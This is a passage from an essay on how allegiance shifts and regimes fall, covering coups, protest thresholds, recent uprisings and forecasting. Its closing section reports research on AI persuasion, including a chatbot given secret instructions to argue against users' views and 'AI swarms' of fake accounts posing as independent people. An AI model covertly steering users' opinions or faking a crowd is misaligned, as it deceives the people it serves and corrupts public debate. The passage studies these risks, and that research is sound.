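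This is why coup plotters used to head for the radio station. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls the method "making a fact", and coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A general who announces that the army is behind him is easier to believe than a captain, and people on the spot find the claim hard to check. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* emphasises that officers cannot easily tell whether a coup in progress has a chance, although choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, compares them to a wavering member of parliament surrounded by one party's supporters and told that everyone else has already decided.

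The plotters of the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 could not keep up the impression that they had already won. They forced a state television presenter to read out their statement, but President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets. Officers who might have believed the coup had succeeded could now see that the president was alive and that crowds were surrounding the tanks. About 250 people died resisting the coup, which was over by the next day.

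The last column of the table shows how unarmed protesters can influence armed men. The protesters give every officer more to lose by staying loyal, and every officer knows that his colleagues see the same crowd. Officers can also stay in the barracks, an option the calculation leaves out. This is less risky for them than mutiny, but it can be just as bad for a president facing 100,000 people.

A weakness of Singh's evidence is that much of it comes from participants who knew how each coup had ended. Officers who joined the winning side might remember its victory as inevitable whether they joined out of belief or fear.

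### What Svolik's count hides

Most dictators who lose power against their will are removed by their own side. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik listed every authoritarian leader who left office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
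|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Removed by a popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassinated | 20 | 7% |
| Removed by foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik concludes that the main conflict in a dictatorship is usually among the people who run it. This supports Tullock's view that dictators should worry about their senior officials, not crowds.

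However, each leader appears in only one row, though many falls have more than one cause. Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, even if it happened during mass protests. Insiders who see a crowd may remove the ruler to save themselves, as Egypt's generals did in 2011. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the 205 leaders in the first row, or about 51, fell during mass protests. Crowds would then have played a part in 113 of the 303 cases (37%), compared with 62 (20%) if only the second and third rows count.

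Conversely, some leaders in the second row fell only once insiders had also abandoned them. Svolik's example of a ruler brought down by the masses is Nicolae Ceaușescu, but the Romanian army had stopped fighting for him.

The count also covers leaders, not governments. When Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party went on ruling the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev still counts as one of the 205. Ben Ali himself took office through a similar removal in 1987. Many of the removals are therefore irrelevant to someone studying when a whole system of rule collapses.

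Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have removed a smaller share of autocrats since the end of the Cold War, and popular revolts a larger share. They think Western governments' changed priorities help explain the decline in coups.

Statistical research suggests that coups during mass protests are more likely to lead towards democracy, while successful coups without protests usually lead away from it. Egypt's 2013 coup, which took place during mass protests but led away from democracy, is an exception.

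### The 3.5% rule

In 2013 the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that no government in a historical data set had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a protest movement's biggest event. The finding became famous as the "3.5% rule". The original data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence.

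The percentage refers to people at a single peak event, usually a demonstration, not to everyone who took part during a campaign. The Commons Library, an archive for activists, explains that a crowd of that size may work by disrupting the economy, revealing wider sympathy or persuading members of the elite that the movement is about to win. The last of these treats defection as a coordination problem, in which each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do.

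The 3.5% rule now has two exceptions, which the Center for American Progress lists as Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–14. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) puts peak participation in Bahrain at over 6% and now describes the rule as a tendency, not a law. Both countries were small monarchies with powerful protectors, Britain for Brunei and Saudi Arabia for Bahrain.

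Bahrain's failure is even more striking than 6% suggests. Fewer than half of its roughly 1.2 million residents in 2010 were citizens, so if nearly all of the protesters were citizens, about 13% of the country's citizens were on the street at once. In Tunisia, the crowd in the capital on the day Ben Ali fled was around 0.1% of the population. Protesters in other towns would raise the figure, but 3.5% would have been about 370,000 people. How the two armies behaved explains these outcomes far better than turnout does.

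Chenoweth also points out that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5% of the population, and that organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as size and often come before it. The protesters in the data were not trying to reach a particular number, so nobody knows whether the rule will hold for movements that aim for 3.5%, as some American organisers did during the protests against President Trump in 2025. A movement could get that many people to attend one well-advertised march without winning over any of the police.

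A very large crowd may also be a result of defections that have already begun, rather than their cause, because people join in large numbers once they think a government is finished. The crowds in Cairo grew after the army said it would not shoot. In the bell-shaped example based on Granovetter's model, 3.5% has no special significance, and a protest can stop growing permanently at 4%.

Protest movements have done much worse recently. The Ash Center at Harvard, where Chenoweth leads a research group, reports that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010. Chenoweth thinks rulers have learned from past uprisings and from one another, and now train soldiers and police not to defect.

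### Five uprisings from 2024 to 2026

In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. The UN human rights office estimated that up to 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. On the night of 4 August, according to Reuters, the army chief and his generals decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India the next day as crowds marched on her residence. The army chief was related to her by marriage, so on Bellin's account he had a reason to stay loyal. But he may have doubted that his soldiers would obey. The army also earns money and prestige from UN peacekeeping, and the UN's human rights chief later said his office had warned the army that it could lose this role. The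 army denied receiving such a message. The economist Muhammad Yunus led an interim government. A court sentenced Hasina to death in her absence in November 2025, and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, her party's old rival, won the election of February 2026.

Assad's government in Syria fell without a mass protest. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, when Assad fled to Moscow. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, which monitors the war, counted 910 deaths in the offensive, very few for a war that had killed hundreds of thousands. Many soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. Assad had announced a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, but it was worth little if his government was about to fall. Among his allies, Russia was busy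 in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Even Alawite officers, who had most to fear from a rebel victory, now had little reason to expect others to keep fighting. The rebel commander, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president in January 2025. The officers' fear proved reasonable in March, when fighters including members of the new government's forces massacred Alawites on the coast. UN investigators put the number of dead in that violence at about 1,400.

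Nepal's government fell in September 2025 after two days of protests. Young people were already angry about corruption when the government blocked 26 social media platforms early that month. Police killed 19 protesters on 8 September. The next day crowds burned parliament and the supreme court, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all. The army did not try to save Oli, but took over the streets that night and helped arrange talks. Protesters discussed candidates for interim leader on Discord, a chat platform, and favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who took office on 12 September. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won the March 2026 election, and Balendra Shah, a former rapper and mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister.

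In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025. Within days the UN human rights office counted at least 22 deaths, a figure the government disputed. On 11 October soldiers from an elite unit called CAPSAT told their colleagues to refuse orders to shoot, and joined the protesters in the capital. The next day the unit claimed command of the whole army. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military had taken power. He became president three days later and promised elections within two years. The same unit had helped to put Rajoelina in power in 2009, so other officers knew it had chosen the winning side before. A researcher using Svolik's categories would have to classify this as either an uprising or a coup, although probably neither the crowd nor the colonel would have succeeded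 alone.

Iran's security forces did not defect. Shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops on 28 December 2025 after the currency collapsed, and within two weeks people across the country were protesting against clerical rule. The government cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, and its forces killed huge numbers of protesters that night and the next. The official toll was 3,117. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, based in the United States, had verified about 7,000 deaths by February, and some estimates were several times higher. After the Shah's generals declared themselves neutral in February 1979, the new rulers built up a separate force, the Revolutionary Guards, to protect their system. Its commanders control large businesses and would have little future under another government. On 28 February American and Israeli air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son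 Mojtaba succeeded him. By mid-September the war had lasted more than half a year, according to News From The States' *More GOP lawmakers break with Trump on Iran* (2026). Because of the war, it is impossible to know how long repression alone would have kept Iranians off the streets.

The four governments that fell are not a typical sample. Ortiz, Burke and Berrada (2026), in *2026, the Year of Protests*, list demonstrations in dozens of countries that year, and hardly any of them brought down a government. They name Serbia as one place where a protest movement did change the government, after a deadly collapse at a railway station in Novi Sad.

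### What cascade models leave out

Many commentators explained the Arab Spring as a cascade that social media had made easier. The writer Tom Slee thought they had become too fond of the idea. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) argues that people who build network models focus on what fits easily into a network, such as information and personal contacts. Organisations, trust, symbols and shared identity are harder to represent, so modellers leave them out without first showing that they are unimportant.

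Tunisia and Egypt both give some support to the argument that established organisations shape uprisings and their outcomes. Tunisia's national trade union had branches all over the country, and its local officials organised strikes that turned scattered protests into a national movement. In Egypt, the young activists who had filled Tahrir Square did poorly in the elections that followed. The Muslim Brotherhood, which had been organising for eighty years, won them, and the army then removed it from power. A model of who joins a crowd cannot explain why the army and the Brotherhood, the two largest organisations in the country, were the only serious competitors for power afterwards.

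A defender of cascade models can answer that organisations work partly by changing thresholds. A union member who knows that her branch has voted to strike can expect hundreds of colleagues to join her, so she needs less reassurance from strangers. The models can include this effect, but they take thresholds as given, so anyone who wants to explain why thresholds were lower in one town than in another still has to study the union.

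Identity causes a more serious problem because it affects who defects as well as how many. Suppose a country has 100 people, of whom 65 belong to one community and have thresholds from 0 to 64, while the other 35 will never join a protest. In the basic model, turnout reaches 65% regardless of who serves in the army. If the army recruits equally from everyone, about 65% of soldiers sympathise with the crowd and the ruler will probably fall. If it recruits only from the 35, no soldier does. Bahrain was close to the second case. Because the thresholds are the same in both cases, a researcher who measured them perfectly could still predict the wrong outcome.

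Slee also doubts that preference falsification explains much. He argues that before an uprising, a nation of people who are pretending looks just like a nation of contented citizens. He cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that obedience and support are the same thing in politics. When Gaddafi fell, almost everyone in Tripoli who had seemed to support him suddenly turned against him, and Slee sees little point in asking what they had really felt.

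List experiments and confidential surveys can roughly detect some of the difference in advance, and a secret ballot can reveal it, although nobody can see it from the street. The difference also affects when an officer changes sides. In the officers' table, a general who admires the president stays loyal until he is 95% sure that the coup will succeed, while one who detests the president needs only 50%. Both obey on an ordinary day, but in a coup it matters to the president which of them commands the capital.

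Slee also disputes the assumption that there is safety in numbers. A government can ignore a small protest, but it may feel forced to crush a large one, as the Chinese government did in Tiananmen Square in 1989. People may join big protests because big protests matter more, even when they are more dangerous. The Hong Kong students who expected a larger march to provoke a crackdown saw the same danger. A cascade requires something that makes each person more willing to join when others do, but this need not be safety. People may also see a chance of winning or feel ashamed to stay at home. Researchers have rarely established what made people more willing to join in a particular uprising.

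Saskia Brechenmacher of the Carnegie Endowment gives more weight to who joins a protest than to how many people do. In ECPS's *To Halt Democratic Backsliding, Protests Must Change the Balance of Power* (2026), she writes that protests can succeed in three ways: by mobilising people who had stayed out of politics, by strengthening allies inside institutions and by weakening support for the ruling coalition. A thousand marchers from a ruling party's own strongholds might achieve more than ten thousand from districts that always vote against it. Lohmann's model implies something similar, because bystanders learn more from unexpected protesters than from committed opponents.

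Organisation mattered again in 2025, after the governments of Nepal and Madagascar fell. Both protest movements were young and had no recognised leader. Nepal's protesters agreed on a former judge whom the army and the president would accept. Madagascar's protesters had nobody ready to take office, so the colonel took it instead.

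## How long shifts take and whether they can be foreseen

How long a change of allegiance takes depends on when you start counting. Nepal's prime minister resigned on the second day of mass protests, but young Nepalis had been angry about corruption for far longer. Private discontent grows first, often over years, and people may then hide it for months or decades. Once enough of them stop hiding it, the visible cascade follows, and afterwards the new order either stabilizes or is reversed. These stages can overlap, since discontent may keep growing while people hide it.

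How long a shift seems to take depends heavily on the starting point, as a well-known remark about 1989 shows. In *The Magic Lantern*, Timothy Garton Ash recalls meeting Havel in Prague on 23 November, the seventh day of protests there. He told Havel that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and that "perhaps in Czechoslovakia it will take ten days!" *Havel's Castle*, in the London Review of Books, puts the actual figure at 24 days.

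The remark counts from a different kind of event in each country, so its figures don't show that the revolutions sped up at a regular rate. The Japan Times (2009) traces Poland's ten years back to Pope John Paul II's first visit home as pope, in 1979. The government's talks with Solidarity did not begin until February 1989, and The Spectator dates the semi-free election to 4 June, so the last stage took only four months. The Czechoslovak count starts with a student march. Counted from Charter 77, the human rights declaration that Havel helped to launch in January 1977, the revolution took almost thirteen years.

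The table below also includes Hungary from 2022 to 2026, where people could answer pollsters fairly freely. The Hungarian dates come from HVG's *Egy kutatás megmutatta, hogy valójában mikor roppant össze a Fidesz* (2026). The last column lists the source for everything up to the fall of the government. Later elections and changes of office are public record.

| Case | Discontent grows | People hide it | Visible change | Aftermath | Source |
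|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1978–79 | Since 1953, or only since 1973 | Unknown | 13 months | Clerical rule still in place | Devlin and Jervis |
| Poland, 1989 | Unknown | Barely, after 1980 | 10 years, or 4 months from the start of talks | Non-communist prime minister within 3 months | The Japan Times; The Spectator |
| East Germany, 1989 | Several years in the late 1980s | Unknown | 66 days | Free election after 4 months | Leipzig youth surveys; Deutschlandmuseum |
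| Czechoslovakia, 1989 | Unknown | Up to 21 years, from the 1968 invasion | 24 days | Free election after 6 months | London Review of Books |
| Romania, 1989 | Unknown | Unknown | 7 days | Iliescu won an election after 5 months | Ivanes |
| Tunisia, 2010–11 | Unknown | Unknown | 4 weeks | President suspended parliament after 10½ years | Bellin |
| Egypt, 2011 | Unknown | Unknown | 17 days | Army removed the elected president after 29 months | Bellin |
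| Hungary, 2022–26 | About 1 year | Not hidden from pollsters | 2 years | Still under way | HVG |

Many cells are marked "unknown" because hardly anyone could run honest surveys in these countries beforehand. The visible change took a month or less in four of the eight cases, but that doesn't show how long people had wanted it. The aftermath can also last much longer than the cascade, as in Tunisia, where democracy lasted more than a hundred times as long as the uprising that produced it.

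### Uprisings that came to nothing

The four-week count for Tunisia starts in December 2010, when the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire. Another vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had done the same in the city of Monastir in March of that year, and no national uprising followed. In 2008, protests in the mining region around Gafsa lasted about six months before the government crushed them. If Ben Ali had stayed in power past January 2011, Bouazizi would probably be as obscure as Trimech, and nobody would list Tunisia as a four-week case.

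To correct for this, researchers need lists that include the failures. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth counted 565 campaigns, begun and ended since 1900, that aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when 65% succeeded, but since 2010 fewer than 34% have. The Ash Center's figure of about 10% since 2010 is lower, though it covers only movements for democracy and includes more recent years.

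Campaigns also tend to take longer than the famous cases did. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan wrote in *Drop Your Weapons* (2014) that the average nonviolent campaign lasts about three years, and the average violent one more than three times as long. Most of the visible changes in the table were much quicker, which is partly why people remember them.

Even these lists leave out many failures, because they include only campaigns of at least 1,000 people. If police arrest the first forty protesters and nobody else turns up, the attempt isn't counted. Someone thinking of starting a protest should therefore expect worse odds than Chenoweth's figures imply.

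Svolik counts 62 dictators who fell to an uprising or stepped down under public pressure between 1946 and 2008, about one a year worldwide. If some 80 countries had dictators in a typical year, each dictator's chance of falling this way was only a little over 1% a year. Including dictators removed by insiders who were reacting to protests might double that.

### Hungary, where people could say what they thought

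Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, had governed Hungary since 2010. They controlled most of the media and had rewritten the electoral rules in their favour, but Hungarians could criticise them without going to prison, and independent pollsters could publish their results. In early 2024 Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider, broke with the party over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case and took over a tiny party called Tisza. On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution.

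The pollster Medián followed the change from the start. These figures are shares of the people who named a party:

| Date | Fidesz | Tisza |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 45% | 25% |
| July 2024 | 43% | 31% |
| September 2024 | 43% | 39% |
| November 2024 | 36% | 47% |
| June 2025 | 36% | 51% |
| January 2026 | 39% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 35% | 58% |
| April 2026, just before the vote | 38% | 56% |
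| Result among residents of Hungary | 36% | 56% |

Tisza gained 22 points in seven months and then only nine in the next seventeen. The change was abrupt at first, but it was publicly visible, and Orbán had a year and a half to respond.

Fidesz had lost many of its supporters before Tisza mattered. Mihály Koltai, a mathematical biologist at Imperial College London, reanalysed Medián's polls using the whole population instead of only those who named a party. According to HVG, Koltai found that Fidesz lost about a quarter of its supporters, 600,000 to 800,000 people, between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. Its support then barely changed until the election.

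Ordinary poll figures can miss a loss like this. Suppose 40 of 100 adults support the government, 40 support the opposition and 20 support nobody. The headline figure is the government's share of those who name a party, which is 50%. If ten people on each side lose interest in politics, the government has 30 supporters out of 60, which is still 50%, even though the data show that the number who support nobody has doubled to 40.

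Koltai also estimated where Tisza's roughly 3.5 million voters came from. About 1.6 million had voted for the opposition alliance in 2022, and 1.5 million had not voted, including up to 300,000 first-time voters. Only about 300,000 had voted for Fidesz. These estimates depend on people's memories of how they voted, but the differences are large. Most of the change came from people who had never supported Orbán, or had not voted for him recently, and now had a party they thought could beat him. This is closer to revealing existing preferences than to persuasion, even though most of these people had little to fear from speaking openly.

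Independent polls predicted Tisza's win. They began to show it ahead in October 2024, and eight of them in April 2026 gave it an average lead of 13.5 points. Most of the eight underestimated the margin, which was 19.4 points among residents. But two pollsters aligned with the government had Fidesz ahead by 2.5 and 5.7 points in the final week.

The pro-government Nézőpont Institute expected Fidesz to win 66 of the 106 constituencies, but Fidesz won 13. The institute's head, Ágoston Sámuel Mráz, later explained that it had underestimated turnout among young Tisza voters and had believed in hidden reserves of less educated Fidesz voters. According to Népszava's *Mráz Ágoston Sámuel* (2026), one of the institute's late surveys had Tisza in the lead, but the staff did not believe it. *Hann Endre gyorsan reagált Mráz Ágoston interjújára* (Haszán, 2026) reports that Endre Hann, the head of Medián,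 replied that Mráz had in effect admitted to lying during the campaign. If Mráz's account is honest, the institute allowed for concealed preferences, as Kuran's theory recommends, but wrongly assumed they favoured Fidesz.

Support shifted fastest after the secret ballot. Tüske (2026), in *Rekordfölényben a Tisza, összeomlóban a Fidesz támogatottsága*, averaged five polls taken in the weeks after the election and got 69% for Tisza and 23% for Fidesz. In late June, 63% of Medián's respondents said they had voted for Tisza (Népszava, *Tovább nőtt a Tisza előnye a Fidesszel szemben a Medián felmérése szerint*, 2026), although it had won 53% of the votes, or about 42% of registered voters. Some people were misremembering or pretending, much as Hale found in Russia after Crimea, and disappointed Fidesz voters may also have stopped answering pollsters. But Fidesz kept losing support. In November,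 Teraz.sk's *Tiszu by volilo 55 percent voličov, Orbánov Fidesz iba 16 percent* (2026) reported Hann's view that no Hungarian party had fallen so steeply since the end of communism.

It is too early to say what form the new order will take. The advocacy report *Breaking the Spell* (2026) describes how the new government moved quickly, and sometimes controversially, to undo Orbán's control of the courts, the presidency and the media. The government has promised to draft a new constitution over twelve to eighteen months and then hold a referendum.

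Hungarians also had an advantage over East Germans in knowing when the decision would come. An election was due in April 2026 regardless of anyone's threshold, so pollsters had to predict only the winner and not the timing.

### Kuran's prediction about predictions

Kuran would expect a shift in Hungary to be easier to foresee than one in East Germany. In *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, written for Project Syndicate during the Arab Spring, he argued that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from saying what they want. He had already argued more generally, in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), that revolutions will keep surprising people.

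A claim that something is unpredictable can be a convenient excuse, so it matters that Kuran said what would refute his. In his 1991 article on Eastern Europe, he wrote that it would be refuted by a theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, or by evidence that preference falsification had played no part in past surprises. He admitted that the second might be possible only in principle.

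In the same 1995 symposium, the sociologist Randall Collins offered his own forecast as a counterexample. In the 1980s he had predicted that the Soviet empire would break up because it had too much territory to defend and too many enemies. He was right, but his forecast covered a span of decades, so a diplomat in Berlin could not have used it to predict what would happen in autumn 1989.

### Models that forecast instability

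Other researchers have tried to forecast over shorter periods. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues used only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. With over 80% accuracy, they could distinguish countries that would have a civil war or a collapse of government within about two years from those that would stay stable.

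That is less impressive than it sounds, because such crises are rare. Suppose a model catches 80% of crises and wrongly flags 20% of quiet countries, and that crises begin in 3 of 160 countries. It will catch two or three of them but also flag about 31 of the other 157 countries, so about 13 of every 14 warnings will be false. Such a list can help an aid agency decide where to keep emergency supplies, but it is too unreliable to justify evacuating embassies in all 34 flagged countries.

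The model also rates divided, half-democratic countries as the most dangerous and full autocracies as fairly safe. This fits the history of civil wars, but Kuran would expect the most hidden opposition in full autocracies. In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (2017), Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder tried to forecast peaceful uprisings specifically. Measures of political opportunity worked better than measures of grievance, but much remained unexplained.

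Ordinary protests are much easier to forecast. *"Beating the News" with EMBERS* (Naren Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that scanned news and social media in ten Latin American countries. It predicted roughly 80% of protests about nine days ahead, and roughly 30% of its warnings were false. But protests happen often in those countries and organisers announce many of them, so these results don't show that the fall of a government can be predicted.

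### Warning signs from lakes

Ecologists take a different approach. Near a tipping point, a system often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its readings swing more widely and each one looks more like the one before. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a lake's food web and saw these signs more than a year before the lake changed state. In another lake, researchers cut off nutrients once the signs appeared and reversed a growing bloom of bacteria. In five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, the signs often appeared, sometimes years ahead, but different indicators agreed poorly.

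The same thing should happen in a threshold model. Suppose a sunny Sunday brings out an extra 1% of the population in the bell-shaped example, where the average threshold is 25%. If the standard deviation is 10, about 0.8% of the population normally protests, and only a fifth of the extra turnout remains one round later. If it is 12, close to the critical value of about 12.2, about 4% normally protests and 72% of the extra turnout remains. Random shocks of the same size then produce about twice as much variance in turnout as they do when the standard deviation is 10.

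An analyst with a few dozen honest weekly counts could tell these two countries apart. Telling 12 from 12.1 would take about 700 counts of each, or more than thirteen years of data, and the thresholds would have to stay constant throughout. So even under ideal conditions, the method can show that a country is near a tipping point, but not how near. Most dictatorships also have no weekly protests to count.

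Some collapses would give no such warning. Krueger and colleagues note that Granovetter's model has the same structure as a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When the fibres are nearly alike, the bundle can snap after the first few break. When they vary a lot, it frays gradually. The breaks come in larger and larger bursts before the end only when the variation is moderate. If people are like fibres, a series of growing but unsuccessful protests is a useful warning in some countries, but in others the absence of such protests doesn't mean a collapse is unlikely. A large enough shock can also push a population past its tipping point even while it still recovers quickly from small ones.

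### Fragile, but when?

Kuran compared his subject to research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. A doctor may know that a patient is at high risk without being able to predict when the heart attack will happen. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of falling each year, several times the usual rate. It still has a 60% chance of lasting another ten years, so an analyst who calls it fragile will probably seem wrong for the whole decade, even if the 5% estimate is right.

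People inside a failing system can know that it is failing without foreseeing where it will fail next. On the day the Berlin Wall opened, according to the New York Review of Books, the Soviet leadership listened to the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, who feared that the Baltic republics would secede, and did not discuss Germany. "I smell an overall collapse," said Ryzhkov. He was right about the Soviet Union but did not foresee what would happen in Berlin that evening. A few months earlier, East German dissidents had told Garton Ash that what had happened in Poland was impossible in their country. He recalls in Index on Censorship that they expected the Wall to still be standing in twenty years.

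Better data on a country's condition might not be enough to predict a revolution. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small group that uses violence to convince the public that anger at the government is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't. A country's underlying conditions affect how many people mobilise only in the first equilibrium. Two equally miserable countries can therefore behave quite differently because their people expect different things. The French sociologist François Chazel reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, and thinks the greatest uncertainty is whether people will mobilise.

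One recent model does put a length on the period of danger. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, assumes that people judge their living standards against what they are used to. After a sudden fall they feel they have lost something and become willing to take risks, but they gradually get used to being poorer. If h is the time it takes them to get halfway used to it, Δ is the size of the fall and ε is the smallest fall that would make revolt worthwhile, the window lasts:

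h × log₂(Δ/ε)

Studies of happiness put h at about 1.4 to 3.1 years. If the fall is eight times the minimum, the window lasts 3h, or roughly four to nine years.

The answer depends heavily on the fall being eight times the minimum. If it is only twice the minimum, the window closes in one and a half to three years. Ova also concedes that people may not lose interest in revolt at the same speed as they get used to a lower income, and that nobody has counted the windows that opened and closed quietly. Hungary's inflation peaked above 25% in January 2023 and Orbán lost about three years later. That is consistent with the formula, but a loss at almost any time before 2032 would have been too.

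If a large enough shock came every 25 years and was followed by a six-year window, a country would spend about a fifth of its time in such windows. Even if every dictator who fell to public pressure fell during a window, the yearly chance of such a fall during a window would be only about 6%. Most of the protests of 2019 to 2024 also failed. Of the six places Ova lists, Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, only the last two changed their government.

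## What AI could change at each step

Private opinion usually changes slowly, but chatbots might speed this up because they can talk to millions of people at once. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots built on 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues.

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with an AI model that argued for one side, and rated it again. On average, their ratings moved 9.4 points more than those of a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved ratings by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among participants who had disagreed at the start. In one of the three experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

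The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and access to personal details about the participant added less than one point. Of the 466,769 claims the team checked, 81% were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% otherwise. The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, since another model was no more convincing when told to make things up.

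Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with written messages, found that leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and that the difference seemed to come from staying on topic and writing coherently. In the 2025 conversations, ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their final training were 3.5 points apart. Extra training for persuasion also raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older GPT-4o. A government or a protest movement wouldn't need the best available model to persuade people this well.

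### Better than debating champions, in writing

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

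The AI's lead seems to have come from its speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners can't skim 300 words the way readers can, so the lead might not carry over to a spoken conversation or speech.

### Eight weeks of hints

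The people in these experiments had agreed to a paid conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for other things. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, some got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, some of the others had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

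If the voters had been deciding on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of hints would have shifted about 1 vote in 100, with a margin of error that included zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 in 100. On a broader measure of attitudes, the hints had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the conversation had an effect of 0.36.

The secretly modified chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw it do so. Those who saw more mentions were no more persuaded, perhaps because the hints were so short. They typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

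The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the open conversation, because the researchers measured it immediately afterward. If that effect faded as the effects did in 2025, it would be about 0.14 a month later, still four times the effect of the hints.

Users of the modified chatbot also rated it as more biased than users of the ordinary one rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues concede that a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it, and could be less restrained than they were. But a pushier chatbot would be easier to detect. So AI can change private opinions quickly when people give it their attention, but they seldom do that in ordinary use.

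### Getting sympathisers to act

A cascade depends more on getting people to act on opinions they already have than on changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

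Most of these extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mostly among people who did not. Different methods worked for each. Of the eight strategies in the second study, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

This is closer to revealing hidden preferences than to persuading anyone, so it matters more for cascades than the debating results do. In Kuran's terms, the AI lowered sympathisers' thresholds. However, signing a petition about animal welfare in Britain is safe, and nobody has tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign something for which they might be fired.

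### Faking a crowd

An AI could also change what people think others want. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns about *AI swarms*, groups of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, adapt to how people respond and need little supervision. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same messages, which made them easy to spot. Accounts that write differently and spend months in different communities could make one operator's opinion look like one that many kinds of people had reached independently.

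In the restaurant example, each diner treats the people ahead as separate sources of information, so a queue of a hundred actors hired by the owner would fill the restaurant. Fake accounts could likewise pass for independent sources. In a reputational cascade, they could instead make a view look safe to express or dangerous to oppose.

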